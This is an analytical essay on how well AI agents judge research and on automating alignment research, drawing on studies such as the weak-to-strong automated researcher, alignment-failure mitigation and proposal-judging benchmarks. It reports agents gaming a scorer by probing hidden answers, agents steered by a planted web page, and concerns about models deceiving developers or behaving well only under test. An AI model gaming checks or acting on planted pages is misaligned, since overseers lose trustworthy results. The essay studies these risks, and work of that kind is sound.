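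The word "taste" matters in practice because forecasters use it too, and in the AI Futures Model it includes setting research directions. The narrower label "experimental taste" describes the benchmark fairly, but forecasters could easily drop "experimental" when they use the benchmark's score.

### Where the main studies place the weakness

| Study | Models | Stage tested | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
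| Si and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Approach choice and experiment design | Blind reviewers of finished projects | Model ideas lost their lead over human ones |
| Zhong and colleagues | Six models, mostly small or cheap | Direction and approach choice | Similarity to later papers | 18% of the human level on ideas |
| Hall and Myers | 19 models, old and new | Direction choice and experiment design | Graders of written proposals | Most leading 2026 models won on design but not on the question |
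| Trehan and Chopra | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 | Direction choice | Authors' recommended next step | 45% to 67.5% agreement |
| Baig and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | Judging proposals | Researchers' preferences | 60% agreement, compared with 77% among researchers |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Claude Opus 5.5 | Experiment design | Measured score | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
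| Kanke | Six models from late 2026 | Direction choice and experiment design | Other models | 47% of experiments were good, but agents ranked them poorly |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Approach choice and experiment design | Later outcome of the work | 59.7% correct |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Every stage except direction choice | Researchers who had studied the question | Engineering succeeded, but both papers were rejected |

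Hall and Myers say the main weakness is in choosing questions, while Zhong and colleagues say it is in concrete approaches. The agents in the shadow evaluations were worst at judging evidence, dropping reasonable hypotheses after weak tests. Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that models rarely checked whether a gain could be due to chance, although the best one still beat the experts.

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies left different tasks to the agent. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the question, so they couldn't have found a weakness in choosing one. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' study ran no experiments, so they had no results to misread, and the study's measure makes approaches harder to match than problems. In political economy, a model can learn standard study designs from published work, whereas Hall and Myers's human graders couldn't agree on which questions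 were important.

The age of the models can't explain every difference in results, because Claude Opus 4.8 did well on TasteVal and badly in the shadow evaluations. The two tests have different standards, and the lack of quick scores in the shadow evaluations probably mattered too.

Agents seem to do well at any stage of research where mistakes show up quickly, and badly where they don't, so it may be misleading to ask which stage they are worst at. They would look strong at implementation because broken code usually crashes, and weak at choosing directions because a poor question can go unnoticed for months. This would also explain why the models in Pan and colleagues' study did worst when the evidence came late. Existing studies can't confirm this explanation, because the speed of feedback nearly always changes with the stage.

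### An experiment that would test every stage

A better experiment would vary the freedom to choose a question separately from the scoring method. It could give everyone the same broad goal, such as cutting the cost of training a model that meets a fixed set of quality standards. Participants would still have to choose a question, for example about slow runs, failed runs or wasted data. But the organisers could score every project by the money it saves when they test the result on a larger model.

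Each project would involve four jobs: choosing the question, choosing the approach, designing and interpreting the experiments, and writing the code. Either an expert or an agent would do each job, which gives 16 kinds of team. Experts and agents would have the same background reading, deadlines and computing power. They would hand over their work as written plans in a common style, so that nobody could tell whether an expert or an agent had written them. Half the teams of each kind would see a score after every run, and the other half would see scores only at the end.

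The gap for each job would be

gap = average result when an expert does the job − average result when an agent does it

Every project includes all four jobs, so every project would help to estimate all four gaps. With 128 projects, an expert would do a given job in 64 and an agent would do it in the other 64. That would give about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between projects. Detecting a difference of that size between two gaps would take twice as many projects, or 256. An expert's attempt on TasteVal cost about $9,100, so 256 projects at that price would cost about $2.3 million. Projects that leave the question open would probably take longer and cost more.

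If the gap comes from how the jobs are scored, it should mostly disappear when all four are scored the same way. If slow feedback is the cause, agents should fall behind in every job, including coding, when they can't see a score. If agents are bad at choosing questions, they should do worse than experts at that job even when they get scores quickly.

The organisers could also ask a panel of researchers to rate each plan before the work begins. Comparing those ratings with the results would show how much to trust the many studies that rely on expert opinion. The organisers could repeat the agents' part with older and newer models to find out whether any gap is growing. The main limit is that an experiment lasting a few months would undervalue questions that take years to yield useful results.

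## What the evidence means for giving alignment research to AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act safely and as people intend, but answers to some of its most important questions can't be scored. If agents judge poorly when there is no score, they may help least with this research.

### Alignment questions with and without a score

Some alignment questions are easy to score. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests can send it several hundred disguised ones, count how often it complies, retrain it and count again. It is much harder to find out whether a future, more capable model would deceive its developers when it had something to gain, because nobody can safely give such a model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to study weaker models, artificial tests and signals inside the network, and then judge how much these reveal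 about the future model.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the ones that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how relevant a test is to real behaviour, choosing which research directions deserve resources, and combining many results into one estimate of whether a model is safe.

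The last of these is easy to get badly wrong. Suppose ten studies find no sign of deception in a model, and each would miss real deception 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all miss it is about 10%.

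Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to catch in agents' work than in people's, even if the agents aren't sabotaging the research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are those reviewers miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose an error, but in alignment an error might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous model.

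### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

The best-known attempt to automate alignment research used a question on which results could be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

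The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a way to train the student to outperform the teacher. The score, called the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the student matches the teacher and 1 if it matches a student trained on correct labels.

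Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own protected workspace. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. A remote server held the correct answers and returned a score for every submission.

The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four published methods. But the agents worked many more hours and started from the researchers' code. They could also submit as often as they liked, which let them partly fit their methods to the test data, as Wen and colleagues concede.

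A fairer test is whether the methods work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still doubled the human result. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of extracting the model's preferences explains this, and they tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models.

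Before the agents started, people had already chosen the problem, the models, the data and the measure, and had removed patterns that would have let an agent guess the answers. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that inspect the model's internals. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few methods and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. A list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance did much worse than the vague directions, because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work.

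The study therefore tested agents on approach choice, experiment design and implementation, and gave them some help with approach choice. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may need variety more than taste, because they can try many directions. The results fit this but don't establish it, because the study didn't compare the directions people picked with equally varied ones picked at random.

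The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. People caught and disqualified these entries. They also built a measure that was hard to cheat and checked how the agents had raised their scores. The newsletter Import AI (2026) undervalues this work when it calls proposing research directions the only meaningful role that people played in the project.

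### Ten alignment failures turned into scored tasks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to retrain a small model. They had to raise its scores on three to five benchmarks at once without making it noticeably worse at general tasks. A separate program scored the models, and another checked the code for cheating.

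The top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The result did not carry over when agents optimised only one benchmark, so the success depended on the choice of measures.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three problems, no human idea scored above zero without making the model worse at general tasks. But the researchers had at most eight hours and never saw a result, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150, so the comparison mostly shows the value of being able to try again.

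Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times from a human idea and 30 times from a direction the agents chose, and the results were similar. Assigned directions did help in the weak-to-strong study, but those were vague and kept the agents working on different things, whereas each starting point here was a specific idea that the agents could abandon after a fair trial. When agents can test about 150 methods, a good first idea may not help much.

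Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that even its open-ended behavioural tests only approximate misbehaviour in real use. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company would need to know before using these methods.

### How well models judge safety proposals

Choosing between research proposals is one part of alignment research that has no automatic score. To build a benchmark of safety proposals, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then rated them from 1 to 5. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the proposals. In each pair, the proposal that counts as correct is the one that a strongly confident researcher preferred and rated at least two points higher.

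Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the best of any model but well below the researchers' 77%. The other 18 models' scores were consistent with guessing. With so few pairs, even Fable 5's score could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing at random would be expected to score almost 60%. There is some evidence of real skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning and improved similarly when it rated proposals one at a time.

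Some of the models' errors seem to come from a specific bias. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right, worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Some of the gap may therefore come from a bias that can be corrected.

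The researchers' ratings are an imperfect standard too. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate about 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. A reader commenting on the post by Baig and colleagues objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Recorded discussions between the researchers showed that 17% of their disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, and 23% from different expectations about what would work. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the ratings were not tested against results. In the Stanford studies, experts' ratings of proposals had almost no correlation with how the projects turned out, so a model that matched the researchers perfectly might still choose poorly.

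### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Much alignment work consists of weighing arguments that no experiment can settle yet. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measures this skill with three benchmarks that Redwood Research built in collaboration with Anthropic. The main one, LMCA, makes up 60% of the index and contains 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings of these arguments and experts' ratings, according to Epoch AI.

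The other two benchmarks each count for 20%. The first checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone. The second has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the practical maximum is about 91, because experts' ratings are too noisy for any model to match perfectly. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, which suggests that models are getting better at judging arguments even where no program can check the answer.

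Opus 5 nevertheless did about as well as chance on the safety proposals. Judging an argument may be a different skill from judging a project, since a project's value also depends on what its experiments are likely to find. The proposal benchmark may also be too small to detect a moderate skill. And the index relies heavily on the judgment of Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments, though other experts checked some.

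### When agents choose the same project

An agent can pick a sensible project and still waste its time if many other agents have picked the same one. Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose a safety project. Fantl (2026) reports in *Dear autonomous researcher* that their choices coincided as often as if each agent had picked at random from about 60 projects. When the agents used a weighted random draw, that number rose to about 890. Of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents, about 119 would share a project in the first case and about eight in the second.

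To draw a project at random, an agent divides the field into five to ten options and weights each by how much promising work it contains. A program then picks one at random according to the weights, and the agent repeats the process with narrower options until it reaches a single project. Listing options and choosing the favourite did not clearly help, because copies of a model tend to have the same favourite.

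An invented example shows why a random draw can beat each agent's best judgment. Suppose ten agents face ten projects, one worth 10 points and nine worth 6, and repeating a project adds nothing. If all ten agents choose the best project, they earn 10 points in total. If each picks a project at random, with equal odds, they earn about 42 on average. If a coordinator gives each agent a different project, they earn all 64. The assigned directions spread out the weak-to-strong agents in roughly this way.

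Repeating a study is useful, especially when the first result may be wrong. Averroes Labs could not measure how much agents lose by working on projects they consider less promising, so it isn't clear that the draw improves research overall. Crowding is also partly a coordination problem, since copies of an excellent judge of projects would still crowd together if they all reached the same verdict.

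Agents' choices were also easy to influence. Averroes Labs wrote a web page recommending the draw and placed it in agents' search results. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the advice from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. The advice was well meant, but someone with worse intentions could presumably steer safety research the same way.

### Who should do which part of the work

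Wen and colleagues want agents to take over well-specified problems so that people can work on vaguer and riskier ones. They say the field has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Evidence from company research groups supports this division of work, since agents there already do much of the implementation.

The main objection to this division is that, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, seemingly routine work contains many small judgments. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. People would have to check thousands of such details, and the more work agents produce, the less time people have for each piece.

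Anthropic suggests a more ambitious approach, in which people mainly build good measures and agents search for whatever improves the scores. The best argument for it is the agents' results on the ten alignment failures, because they made progress on every one and their methods passed tests the agents hadn't seen. The approach also doesn't rely on research taste, because agents can make many attempts instead of good guesses. But it works only where a measure exists and is hard to cheat. If a model learns to behave well only when it recognises a test, a better score could hide the problem that people most need to find.

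Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that agents must learn to do fuzzy tasks reliably before people depend on them for safety assessments. Cooper and colleagues also favour deliberately improving judgment, so that models become useful for reducing risk before they gain the most dangerous abilities. Early evidence suggests that training can help. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning made models better at evaluating arguments.

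Most of that improvement came from recognising poor arguments, many of them written by models, which is easier than choosing between two good ones. A deeper problem is that if people misjudge a question, training on their verdicts teaches a model to be persuasive instead of right. Bowkis and colleagues describe two possible solutions. Developers could train models on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill transfers, or they could break a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Both approaches have unsolved problems, because nobody can confirm the transfer without knowing the right answers, and the parts are hard to recombine when their errors are correlated.

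Lermen (2026), in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, opposes automating AI research altogether. He argues that it could cause an irreversible alignment failure, because human oversight breaks down at scale while AI systems accelerate their own improvement. His case is strongest for decisions that allow only one attempt. A method that works nine times out of ten is excellent for improving a benchmark but unacceptable for deciding whether to release a system that could escape control.

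The usual reply is that refusing AI help may be more dangerous if capability research is automated anyway. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats automation as an especially important way to use AI labour for safety, but also sets out how it could fail. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable, and he hopes that models somewhat below superintelligence could do thousands of years' worth of research in a few months.

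Leike's optimism depends partly on the premise, which he stated in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. The evidence for this is mixed. Wen and colleagues understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them, and the experts who graded the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues readily found serious flaws. But safety researchers' first ratings of proposals agreed barely more often than coin flips would. Checking finished work against its code and data seems manageable today, but judging what is worth doing, or what a body of work implies about a future system, does not seem much easier than doing the research.

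### Whether capability research would speed up more

If agents are better at implementation than at judgment, they might speed up alignment research less than capability research, which makes models more powerful. Suppose implementation takes 80% of the time in capability research and 50% in alignment research, judgment takes the rest, and agents make only implementation ten times faster. By the speedup formula, capability research would then go 3.6 times as fast and alignment research 1.8 times as fast. If agents sped up judgment tenfold as well, both would go ten times as fast.

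These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Alignment research probably depends more on unscored judgment than capability research does, because capability researchers can usually train a model, test it and try again, while alignment researchers often can't observe what they care about. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that capability research can recover from failure and that revenue eventually shows whether it worked. Capability research may therefore be easier to automate, even if people work hard on automating alignment.

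On the other hand, much alignment research is ordinary engineering. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that it plausibly involves many of the same tasks as other machine learning, such as debugging large programs and finding good data. Capability researchers also make judgments that no quick score can check, such as which small-scale results will hold in an expensive training run. They may also run short of computing power sooner than alignment researchers. The human proposals behind the safety benchmark were designed for one or two people with $15,000 of computing a month, so extra labour might achieve more on such projects than on experiments that need thousands of processors.

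Even if alignment research needs more judgment than capability research, it falls behind only if people can't supply enough. In the example, doubling the number of alignment researchers would bring the total speedup to 3.6 and remove the difference, if they could work on separate projects. A company could do this fairly quickly by moving experienced staff from capability research. Training new researchers takes years, and the low agreement among safety researchers suggests that adding people won't automatically add good judgment.

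Extra staff would help least with deciding whether a new model is safe. Many teams can run tests at once, but someone has to understand how the results fit together and which assumptions they share. That gets harder as agents produce more results. If a company sets its release date by the pace of capability research, this judgment is the part of alignment work most likely to be rushed.
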